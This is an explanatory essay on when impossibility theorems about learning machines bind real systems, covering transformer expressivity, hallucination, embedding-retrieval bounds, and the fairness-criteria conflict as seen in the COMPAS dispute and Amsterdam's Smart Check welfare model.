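# Impossibility results about learning machines that held up in practice

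## What an impossibility theorem claims and when it constrains a real system

An impossibility theorem, also called a limitative result, is a proof that no method of a stated kind can do a certain thing. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computer program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Researchers have since proved many such theorems about learning machines, which are programs that work out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote.

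An impossibility theorem can seem like a reason to stop trying, and sometimes it is. But people sometimes overread the theorem, concluding more than its premises and statement support. Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) proved limits on simple neural networks, and many readers took them to apply to neural networks in general. We therefore need to know what would have to be true for a given theorem to constrain a system that somebody has built.

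### Premises, methods and the forbidden goal

An impossibility theorem derives a contradiction from a goal, a class of methods ("every classifier", "every network of this type") and some premises about the setting. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021), a philosophical study of impossibility proofs in physics, divides the premises into physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, and the theoretical framework around both. Its main point is that a contradiction does not show which part to give up. People usually give up the goal, because the rest looks like settled knowledge.

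His central case is a 1967 theorem by the physicists Coleman and Mandula, which showed that the symmetries of space and time can combine with the internal symmetries of particles only trivially, without mixing. Most physicists stopped looking for a way to mix them. Within a few years three separate groups had done so, in what is now called supersymmetry, though none had set out to get around the theorem. They had used a more general kind of algebra than the one Coleman and Mandula assumed. The theorem came with five explicit conditions, but the restriction to the narrower kind of algebra was not among them.

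As a simpler example, a machine that compares a temperature with a single cut-off, giving one answer above it and the other below, cannot pick out the comfortable range from 18 to 22 degrees. It would have to answer "no" at 10, "yes" at 20 and "no" at 30. If the cut-off lies between 10 and 20, then 20 and 30 get the same answer. If it lies anywhere else, 10 and 20 do. More training data or a faster computer would not help. A machine with two cut-offs can pick out the range, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the theorem covers only machines with one.

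Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, are a similar case. In a transformer, each position in a text collects information from other positions through attention. Several proofs assume "hard" attention, where each attention unit takes information from exactly one position. Under that premise, no transformer of fixed depth can determine whether a long string of bits contains more ones than zeros. Real transformers use "soft" attention, a weighted average over many positions. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that small transformers learned this majority task. Some that were trained only on strings of up to 32 bits still succeeded on strings of 256 bits.

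A theorem can also cover a narrower class of methods than it appears to. The theories that Altabaa and colleagues tested all concern a single pass through the network, so they don't cover a model that writes out intermediate steps. When the researchers let GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, reason step by step before answering, it solved most of their task settings up to the largest size they tried.

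The exact wording of the goal also matters, because proving a goal impossible does not rule out a weaker one. Wantzel's theorem shows that a compass and straightedge cannot trisect every angle exactly, but they can get as close as anyone wants. Repeated bisection gives a quarter of the angle, then a sixteenth, then a sixty-fourth, and the sum of these pieces approaches a third.

### Worst case, average case, every case

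A worst-case theorem shows that every method fails on at least one input, but not how often such inputs occur. An average-case theorem concerns performance over inputs drawn from a stated distribution. A few theorems hold in every case that meets their premises, and these are the hardest for a real system to avoid.

An algorithm can perform far better in ordinary use than in the worst case. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) gives the simplex method as perhaps the most famous example. Simplex solves linear programs, which optimize a linear quantity under linear constraints. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed linear programs on which its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. In practice, simplex routinely handles millions of variables and easily outperforms the first algorithm with a good worst-case guarantee.

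Proofs that the simplex algorithm is fast on average already existed, but researchers did not accept them as an explanation of its speed in practice. Spielman and Teng's *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* describes a measure between worst-case and average-case running time. It takes the worst input, changes it slightly at random, and measures the expected running time. Simplex is fast by this measure because, although some inputs make it slow, a small random change to them is enough to make its expected running time short.

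Worst-case theorems can still be useful. Roughgarden names security as an exception where they are, because an attacker may look for the exact input that breaks the system.

For language models, the clearest illustration is a theorem about hallucination, the production of false content. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, state a strong form of it, in which the correct answers can be fixed so that every language model errs on infinitely many inputs. The proof lists all computable language models in a sequence where each appears infinitely often. It then pairs each possible input with the next model in the sequence and declares correct some answer that this model does not give. Every model is therefore wrong infinitely often. At least one journalist concluded that hallucinations "can't be stopped".

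But an infinite set of inputs can still be very improbable. Suppose half of all questions are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and so on. There are infinitely many questions longer than twenty characters, but together they make up only about one question in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good training data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, a suitable algorithm can make the probability of error as low as one likes, which is consistent with the negative theorem. Their result doesn't show that any existing model comes close to such low error, but it does show that the negative theorem can't be the reason a model falls short. The negative theorem also assumes the worst case for both the inputs and the correct answers.

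### Four kinds of limit

Limitative results about learning machines differ a lot in what could get around them. Four kinds come up again and again.

Some impossibility theorems rest on arithmetic identities, equations that tie quantities together so that nobody can set them all freely. For example, two departments cannot each receive 60 percent of the same budget. No amount of data, computing power or cleverness changes that, and the limit holds in every case, not just the worst one. The only options are to ask for less or to change one of the quantities in the equation.

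A quantity is **non-identifiable** when it takes different values in models that fit the available data equally well. For example, if we know only that x + y = 10, then x might be 3 and y 7, or x might be 4 and y 6, and repeating the measurement of the sum won't determine which. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), traces this to information lost between the cause and the data, so more data of the same kind cannot recover it. A separate measurement of x would resolve the ambiguity. An assumption about x would too, but the answer would be only as reliable as the assumption.

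**Lower bounds on data or model size** state that a task needs at least a certain number of examples, or a model of at least a certain size. One example concerns search engines that use an embedding model, which turns every document and every query into a vector of d numbers. The search returns the k documents whose vectors score highest against the query's. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how large d must be so that every possible set of k documents out of n is the exact result of some query.

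Their proof is a packing argument. Give every vector length one, and require each wanted document to outscore each unwanted one by at least 2γ. Now take two different sets of k documents. Some document belongs only to the first set and some other document only to the second, so the queries for the two sets must rank this pair in opposite orders, each by the full margin. That forces the two query vectors to lie at least 2γ apart. Draw a ball of radius γ around every query. The balls do not overlap, and all of them fit inside one larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives

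C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, returning every possible pair takes at least 12 dimensions, and returning every possible set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096, and web-scale search mostly gets by on fewer than 1,000. A bound like this never forbids the goal outright. It puts a price on it.

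In a **computational hardness** result, a solution exists and the input determines it, but no fast method finds it on all inputs. Most such results rest on conjectures that nearly all computer scientists believe, and most concern the worst case. Roughgarden notes that almost every natural way of sorting points into groups is hard in this sense, but that simple algorithms regularly find sensible groups in real data. He suggests this is because data with real groups in them are easier to sort than the worst case.

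An information-theoretic limit holds regardless of computing power because the data do not contain the answer. For example, the equation x + y = 10 does not determine x or y. Overcoming such a limit requires different data or further assumptions.

A computational limit applies when the data contain the answer but no one can extract it in feasible time. For example, the product of two primes determines both primes, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them when they are large enough. A better algorithm may move such a limit if the theorem behind it covers only some algorithms or only the worst inputs.

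Brcic and Yampolskiy instead sort impossibility results by mechanism into five groups: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs and intractability. They put Turing's theorem under deduction, with other proofs that rely on self-reference. They put the conflict between fairness criteria under tradeoffs and the limits on deducing someone's preferences under indistinguishability, which matches the first two kinds above. They report that some of the theorems they collected are too specific, or depend on implicit assumptions that restrict where they apply.

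### When a theorem binds

An impossibility theorem constrains a real system when the system meets the theorem's assumptions, someone wants the system to do what the theorem rules out, the system falls short in the way the theorem predicts, and no other cause explains the shortfall better.

Checking the first of these mostly means comparing the proof with a description of the system, as with hard and soft attention. The second is easy to forget. Perhaps nobody needs a search engine that can return every conceivable set of documents, and benchmarks test only a tiny fraction of those sets. Weller and colleagues calculate that one collection of 325,000 documents contains about 7 × 10^91 possible sets of twenty, of which its benchmark tests 3,357. They reply that users increasingly combine conditions with "and" and "or", which can make almost any set of documents the right answer to some query.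 That seems a fair forecast, but we don't yet know how many of those sets people will ask for.

The fourth condition, ruling out other causes, is the hardest to establish. The others can be checked by examining the system, what people want from it, and its errors. Ruling out other causes requires knowing what would have happened without the theorem's obstacle, and a real system usually has several things wrong with it at once. This is even harder for learning machines, because a theorem about what a network can represent doesn't cover what training will find. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) points out that the right parameter settings may exist without training ever reaching them. From the outside, that failure looks the same as one where no such settings exist.

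The standard case is parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. Transformers are bad at it, although those with soft attention can express it. Hahn's 2020 proof, described in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), shows only that no hard-attention transformer of constant depth can compute parity. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin argue that the difficulty lies in training, which is unlikely to reach the parameter settings the task requires. Flipping any single bit changes the answer to a parity question, and they prove that a transformer which fits such a sensitive function must sit in a very steep, narrow dip in the landscape of possible settings.

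The experiments by Altabaa and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained their networks on 65,536 eight-bit examples, although only 256 different eight-bit strings exist. Accuracy on those training examples stayed between 49.7 and 59.1 percent, little better than chance. If the problem were that the networks could not represent parity at long lengths, they should still have learned it for eight bits. Several theories therefore correctly predicted that transformers would fail, but their explanations were probably wrong.

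Changing one factor at a time can sometimes separate the causes. In the same study, small transformers failed to learn whether a graph contains a given edge when training gave them feedback only on the final answer. They learned the same task when training gave them feedback on every edge, so a limit on what the network can represent did not cause the earlier failure.

The embedding bound shows how long such a question can stay open. Weller and colleagues built the LIMIT test from very simple questions about who likes what, with 50,000 documents and two correct documents per question. The best embedding models returned fewer than a fifth of the correct documents in their top 100 results. Models scored better with larger dimensions, as one would expect if dimension were the obstacle. Training a model on similar questions barely helped.

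Still, the numbers do not fit the theorem very well. LIMIT's small version has only 46 documents. For pairs drawn from these documents, the bound requires just three dimensions at γ = 0.1, and Weller and colleagues fitted all the pairs into 12 by adjusting the vectors directly. Models with up to 4,096 dimensions still failed on this version, and the researchers acknowledge that this suggests other weaknesses.

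Later work has mostly supported that point. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two independent studies which found that geometry is not the main difficulty on LIMIT, and adds that embedding models also often do far worse on realistic benchmarks than their document vectors would allow. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the best achievable quality needs a dimension that grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. However, *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) examined 500 failed searches by hand and attributed 40.2 percent of them to insufficient dimension. That paper proposes a remedy for this kind of failure and uses different data, so its figure does not show that the theorem explains the LIMIT results, though dimension may still limit some product searches. On LIMIT, the theorem's premises held and the shortfall appeared, but the bound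 is too weak to account for it, so the theorem is not what limits performance there.

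## The COMPAS dispute and the proof that fairness criteria conflict

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 a news organization reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that sold it, disputed this, as did several researchers. The two sides had used different measures of fairness, and within a year two proofs showed that a tool like COMPAS could not have satisfied both. Readers can check the link between these proofs and COMPAS's shortfall with simple arithmetic.

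### What ProPublica counted

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire soon after arrest, and the software gives them a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. At the time of the dispute, the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters at this non-profit news organization obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They matched them by name and date of birth to court records up to April 1, 2016. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. If a defendant's score was medium or high, they took the tool to have flagged that person as a future reoffender. For Black and white defendants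 they found:

| | Black, not flagged | Black, flagged | White, not flagged | White, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

Each group has its own confusion matrix, a table that compares the tool's predictions with what happened. Flagged people who reoffended are true positives (TP), and flagged people who did not are false positives (FP). Among the people the tool did not flag, those who reoffended are false negatives (FN) and the rest are true negatives (TN).

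The false positive rate (FPR) is FP/(FP + TN), the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged. It was 805 out of 1,795, or 44.9 percent, for Black defendants and 23.5 percent for white defendants. The false negative rate (FNR) is FN/(FN + TP), the share of reoffenders whom the tool missed. It was 28.0 percent for Black defendants and 47.7 percent for white defendants. Error-rate balance requires both rates to be equal across groups, and COMPAS failed on both. False positives, which harm the defendant, were more common for Black people, and false negatives, which favor the defendant, were more common for white people. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased.

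These gaps can lead directly to unequal punishment. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers a court that gives everyone flagged the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among non-reoffenders, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by the gap between the maximum and minimum, multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If flagged defendants were jailed for a year and the rest released, Black non-reoffenders would serve about two and a half months more on average than white ones. Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. The odds that COMPAS flagged a non-reoffender were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

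### What the defenders counted

Northpointe measured the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, TP/(TP + FP), which is called the positive predictive value (PPV). It was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. Predictive parity requires the PPV to be equal across groups, and Northpointe argued that COMPAS came close enough. A judge had about the same reason to expect a new arrest from a flagged defendant of either race.

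In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp tested in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* whether a given COMPAS score went with the same rate of rearrest for Black and white defendants. They could not test full calibration within groups, which also requires that rate to equal the score, because a COMPAS score, such as 7, is not a probability. The rates were close. Police rearrested 35 percent of Black and 29 percent of white defendants with low scores, 56 and 53 percent of those with medium scores, and 75 and 73 percent of those with high scores. Adding race to a regression that already included the score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction.

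Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed these scores for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial, which bears on whether Broward County should have used them this way. They said ProPublica should not have relied only on a grouping of medium scores with high ones. But the disparity remained when Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as flags. The false positive rates fell to 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a larger ratio than before.

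### The equation that connects the criteria

Chouldechova showed that these quantities are tied together. Write p for a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Then in every group

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

To see why, write the false positive rate as a product of three fractions:

FP/(FP + TN) = (TP + FN)/(FP + TN) × FP/TP × TP/(TP + FN).

The terms TP + FN and TP cancel, so the two sides are equal. The first fraction on the right is the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender, which is p/(1 − p). The second is the number of wrong flags per correct flag, which is (1 − PPV)/PPV. The third is the share of reoffenders the tool flagged, which is 1 − FNR.

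Suppose two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates. Then the last two factors are the same for both groups but the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ. For example, suppose one group of 100 people has 50 reoffenders and another group of 100 has 20. A tool flags 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group are reoffenders. It therefore flags 30 reoffenders and 20 others in the first group, and 12 reoffenders and 8 others in the second. The false positive rate is 40 percent in the first group (20 of 50) and 10 percent in the second (8 of 80).

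The one exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Its PPV is 100 percent and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so its false negative rates can be equal too. COMPAS flagged many people wrongly, so the exception does not apply to it.

In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. The first factor is therefore 0.51/0.49 = 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.39/0.61 = 0.64 for white defendants. A tool with equal PPVs and equal FNRs would have a false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. A more accurate tool would lower both false positive rates and narrow the gap in percentage points, but the ratio would stay at 1.63 as long as the tool wrongly flagged anyone.

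The observed ratio was 44.9/23.5, or about 1.9, rather than 1.63, because COMPAS did not have exactly equal PPVs or FNRs. From the counts in the table, the second factor is 0.588 for Black defendants and 0.691 for white defendants, a ratio of 0.85. The third is 0.720 and 0.523, a ratio of 1.38. The product, 1.63 × 0.85 × 1.38 = 1.91, must match the observed ratio because the equation only rearranges the counts. The informative number is 1.63, the disparity that would have remained if Northpointe had equalized PPVs and FNRs.

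The remaining factor of 1.38 reflects the difference in base rates rather than a separate flaw in the tool. When everyone faces the same cut-off, a group with a higher base rate will usually have more of its members above it, both reoffenders and non-reoffenders. Chouldechova notes that such a group will generally have a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, which is the pattern ProPublica found.

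A designer can still choose which quantity to leave unequal. One option is to keep PPV equal and lower the Black false positive rate to match the white one, but Chouldechova calculates that the tool would then miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders. Another is to let PPV differ and equalize both error rates, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group. She thinks this may be preferable in some cases, and finds that allowing even a small difference in PPV makes a wide range of error rates possible. The criteria are therefore strictly incompatible only when equality must be exact, and the severity of the conflict in practice is a matter of degree.

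### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's equation concerns a yes-or-no flag. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for probability scores. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score among reoffenders is the same in both groups, and the average score among non-reoffenders is the same in both groups. They showed that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

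The proof starts from calibration. If ten people in a group have a score of 0.3, three of them reoffend, so their scores add up to the number of reoffenders among them. The same is true at every other score, so the average score in the whole group equals its base rate p. Now let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. The group's average score is also (1 − p)x + py. Setting this equal to p and rearranging gives

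x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0. Every reoffender then has a score of 1 and every non-reoffender a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. For example, if the base rates are 51 and 39 percent and reoffenders average 0.6 in both groups, non-reoffenders must average 0.42 in the first group and 0.26 in the second.

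If the base rates are equal, the equations for the two groups are the same and the contradiction disappears. A tool can then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, although that score would be useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues treat finding the most accurate score that meets the conditions as a separate problem.

Approximate fairness does not avoid the theorem entirely. If the three conditions hold to within a small margin ε, the case must lie within f(ε) of perfect prediction or of equal base rates, where f(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does. COMPAS was close to neither, since the base rates were 12 points apart and Flores and colleagues found that a random reoffender scored higher than a random non-reoffender only about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

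Neither proof depends on how the score is produced. Kleinberg and colleagues allow any rule that turns known facts about a person into a score, and assume the rule already has the correct probability for every set of facts. More training data would therefore not help unless it brought new facts that made prediction nearly perfect. Hiding race from the tool doesn't help either. Long (2020) points out in *Fairness in machine learning* that COMPAS does not use race as an input. Adding race as an input would not resolve the conflict, since the theorem also covers rules that can tell the groups apart.

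The theorem also applies to human judges, because a judge who detains some defendants and releases others sorts people into the same four cells as COMPAS does. If groups differ in their base rates and the judge makes mistakes, the judge's decisions cannot satisfy all the fairness criteria at once. This is harder to see in a judge's record because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have reoffended if released. Replacing COMPAS with judges would not make it possible to satisfy all the criteria, though there may be other reasons for or against doing it.

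### An error in ProPublica's data

Many researchers tested new fairness methods on ProPublica's data before anyone publicly pointed out a mistake in it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the mistake by plotting when defendants received their scores. The court records ended on April 1, 2016, so two years of follow-up were possible only for people scored by April 1, 2014. ProPublica correctly dropped people scored after that date who had no new arrest, but it kept those who had one. The data set of 7,214 people therefore included 998 reoffenders who should have been dropped. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

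| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The false positive rate did not change, because it depends only on people who did not reoffend. The false negative rate barely changed, because COMPAS had flagged 62 percent of the extra reoffenders, close to the 63 percent it had flagged among the reoffenders who belonged in the data.

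ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The correction weakens the other side's figures more. The gap in PPV grows from about four points to six, so predictive parity holds less closely than it appeared to in 2016. Only about half of the people COMPAS flagged went on to reoffend. The base rates are also further apart in relative terms, and in Chouldechova's equation the disparity that would remain if PPVs and FNRs were equal rises from 1.63 to about 1.7.

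### Is every criterion a requirement of fairness?

The conflict between calibration and equal false positive rates is a problem only if we have reason to want both, and the philosopher Long argues that we don't. He thinks fairness requires a decision-maker to weigh the harm of detaining someone needlessly against the harm of releasing someone who reoffends, and to set the cut-off accordingly. Once the cut-off is right, he argues, calibration is necessary for fairness, because otherwise the same score would mean different risks for different people. He considers equal false positive rates neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

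Long's main argument is that equalizing false positive rates would require a different cut-off for each group when the score is calibrated and base rates differ. At some scores, the court would have to detain white defendants and release Black defendants who were equally likely to be rearrested. He then imagines that a high score brings a cash payment instead of jail. Equal false positive rates would now require Black defendants to reach a higher score than white defendants to get the money, which does not seem fair to them.

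The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a related argument with coins. Suppose everyone holds a coin labeled with its true chance of heads, and a predictor reads the label and forecasts heads if the chance is above one half. In one room, 80 people have coins with a 75 percent chance of heads and 20 have coins with a 25 percent chance. In another room, the numbers are reversed. On average, 35 coins in the first room land tails, and the predictor wrongly forecasts heads for 20 of them, or 57 percent. In the second room, 65 land tails, and it wrongly forecasts heads for 5 of them, or 8 percent. Yet the predictor used the best available information and ignored which room anyone was in, so it is hard to see whom it treated unfairly.

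The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error rates because they concern how we act, whereas predictive accuracy mainly concerns what we should believe. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, describe a view of this kind, in which unequal error rates matter when they imply that a wrongful punishment counts for more or less depending on the person's group. In ProPublica's original counts, COMPAS wrongly flagged about three Black defendants for every two Black reoffenders it missed, and about three white defendants for every four white reoffenders it missed. If we infer the weight given to each kind of error from how often it happens, needless detention seems to count for less when the defendant is Black.

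Long can answer that the cut-off expresses how much each error matters, and everyone faced the same one. The coin example supports him, since it also produces very different ratios of errors in the two rooms. But a court isn't much like the coin example, where the printed chances are correct by assumption and nobody's chance of heads depends on how the authorities have treated people in that room. Long claims only that unequal false positive rates do not show COMPAS to be unfair, not that it is fair.

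Loi and Heitz accept that fairness cannot require equal error rates in every possible case, but they argue that the same is true of calibration. They count a practice as unfair if it makes people worse off because they belong to a socially important group. In their first example, a recommendation system with uncalibrated scores can do this by giving one group worse guidance than another. In their second, a decision-maker also uses uncalibrated scores, but the error rates are equal and neither group is worse off. They conclude that an example in which a criterion matters does not show that the criterion is a general rule.

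Calibration is also a weak safeguard on its own. A tool that gave every Black defendant a score of 0.51 and every white defendant a score of 0.39 would be perfectly calibrated within each group on ProPublica's original figures, even though it scored people by race alone. So even someone who agrees with Long needs to ask for more than calibration.

The conflict was known before 2016. Long notes that Hunter and Schmidt wrote in 1976 that two closely related definitions of fairness "almost invariably conflict." It is still disputed whether the theorem rules out anything worth having. If Long is right, courts had no reason to seek the equal error rates that COMPAS failed to achieve. If error rates matter even in some cases, courts in those cases have to sacrifice one fairness criterion for another.

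### Rearrest and reoffending

Both sides used new arrests as a proxy for new crimes. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation, because many offenders are never caught. She cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, tests of fairness based on arrests may be misleading.

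Suppose 50 out of 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, and police arrest 40 of the 50 in the first group but 30 in the second. The groups reoffend at the same rate, but their recorded base rates are 40 and 30 percent. A score calibrated to these records would rate the first group as riskier on average. It would pass the test that Flores and colleagues applied, since that test also relies on arrests. They acknowledge that racial differences in rearrest rates reflect the criminal justice system as well as defendants' behavior.

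The theorems apply to any outcome, but groups may have different base rates for one outcome and equal rates for another. In this example, the criteria conflict when the tool predicts rearrest. The groups reoffend at equal rates, so for reoffending one of the exceptions applies and the proof doesn't rule out meeting all the criteria. In Broward County the rearrest rates did differ, but nobody has measured how many of those defendants actually reoffended, so we don't know whether the criteria also conflict for the outcome that courts care about.

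## Amsterdam's welfare model and the size of the fairness conflict

Broward County used a tool built by another organization, and the argument about its fairness came afterwards. Amsterdam built its own model, called Smart Check. The city chose a definition of fairness before relying on the model and tested for bias at each stage. Smart Check still treated groups unequally in its trial, and the city abandoned it in 2023. The conflict between fairness criteria explains less of this failure than one might expect.

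### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find something. The city disclosed the model and its results to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which published the most detailed account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

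Smart Check computed a risk score from 15 features and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The features included the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that might stand in for them, such as postal codes.

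The city chose the false positive share as its fairness criterion, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. A needless investigation harms the person investigated, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It considered equalizing the false discovery rate (FDR) instead, the share of flags that are wrong (1 − PPV), but decided that this measure was too narrowly about efficiency.

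Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The base rates can be calculated from the table. Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share of the group that did not need investigating, which was 53 percent for Dutch applicants and 40 percent for non-Dutch applicants. The base rates were therefore about 47 and 60 percent. The model flagged 44 percent of the Dutch applications that warranted investigation and 59 percent of the non-Dutch ones.

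Chouldechova's equation gives 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44 for non-Dutch applicants. These results match the false positive rates in the table, so the published figures are consistent. If the two groups had had equal FDRs and equal false negative rates, the first factor would still have made the false positive rate 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, compared with the actual ratio of 1.70.

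Lighthouse Reports obtained results for three data sets (the training and test data, a trial run on recent applications, and the live pilot) and does not state which one these figures describe. The training and test data seem more likely because the base rates fit that data, where more than half of the cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. However, the false positive share is 1.29 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, which fits the 30 percent gap reported for the trial run. If the figures do come from the training and test data, the base rates describe people whom the city had already decided to investigate, not applicants in general.

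### What the city had to choose

Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share across groups, which conflicts with equalizing false positive rates. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the share of its members who did not need investigating. With base rates of 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants, equal false positive shares make the false positive rate about 1.3 times as high (53/40) for non-Dutch applicants, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

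Equal false positive shares are compatible with equal FDRs. Suppose the model flags 40 of every 100 applications in each group, and 24 of those flags are correct. Both criteria hold. But if 47 of the Dutch applications and 60 of the non-Dutch ones warrant investigation, the false negative rates are 49 and 60 percent. This is why the city had to pick a criterion, and why someone could always point to another one that the model failed.

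The impossibility result does not explain why the model missed the criterion the city picked, because no theorem rules out equal false positive shares on their own.

### The reweighting and the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

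To correct the model, the city changed how much each training example counted. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the opposite. This weakens the association between nationality and the label, which a model can otherwise learn through features correlated with nationality. After retraining, the false positive shares of the two groups were almost the same.

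Lighthouse Reports found that other gaps grew. The gap in false discovery rate (FDR) between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants became substantially larger, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else also increased. Lighthouse Reports argues that the larger FDR gap was mathematically guaranteed, because when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates "invariably" enlarges the gap in FDR, in the share flagged, or in both.

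The theorem doesn't imply this. It only prevents all the gaps in its criteria from reaching zero together. With the same base rates, a better model could flag 80 percent of the applications that warrant investigation and 10 percent of the rest, in both groups. The gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 points to zero. The false discovery rates would be 12 and 8 percent, narrowing that gap from about 6 points to about 5. The model would flag 43 percent of Dutch and 52 percent of non-Dutch applicants, half the previous gap in the share flagged.

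Lighthouse's claim is closer to the truth for a model that doesn't get more accurate. One way to equalize false positive rates is to lower the cut-off for Dutch applicants. The extra people flagged would usually be doubtful cases, so the Dutch FDR, already the higher of the two, would rise further. Reweighting changes the model less directly, but it also adds no information about the applicants. The theorem does not connect a gap between nationalities with a gap between parents and non-parents, so the change for parents was a side effect of this particular correction.

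Before the live pilot, the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, stated that the Smart Check model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selected applications better than staff did. The mid-2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that warranted investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the project, and caseworkers resumed screening.

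Some of the weak performance probably came from the change in population. If only 7 percent of Dutch applicants warranted investigation and the model kept the error rates in the table above, nearly nine out of ten of its flags would be wrong, compared with four out of ten in the table. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low for real applicants and that raising it would easily have fixed the excess flags.

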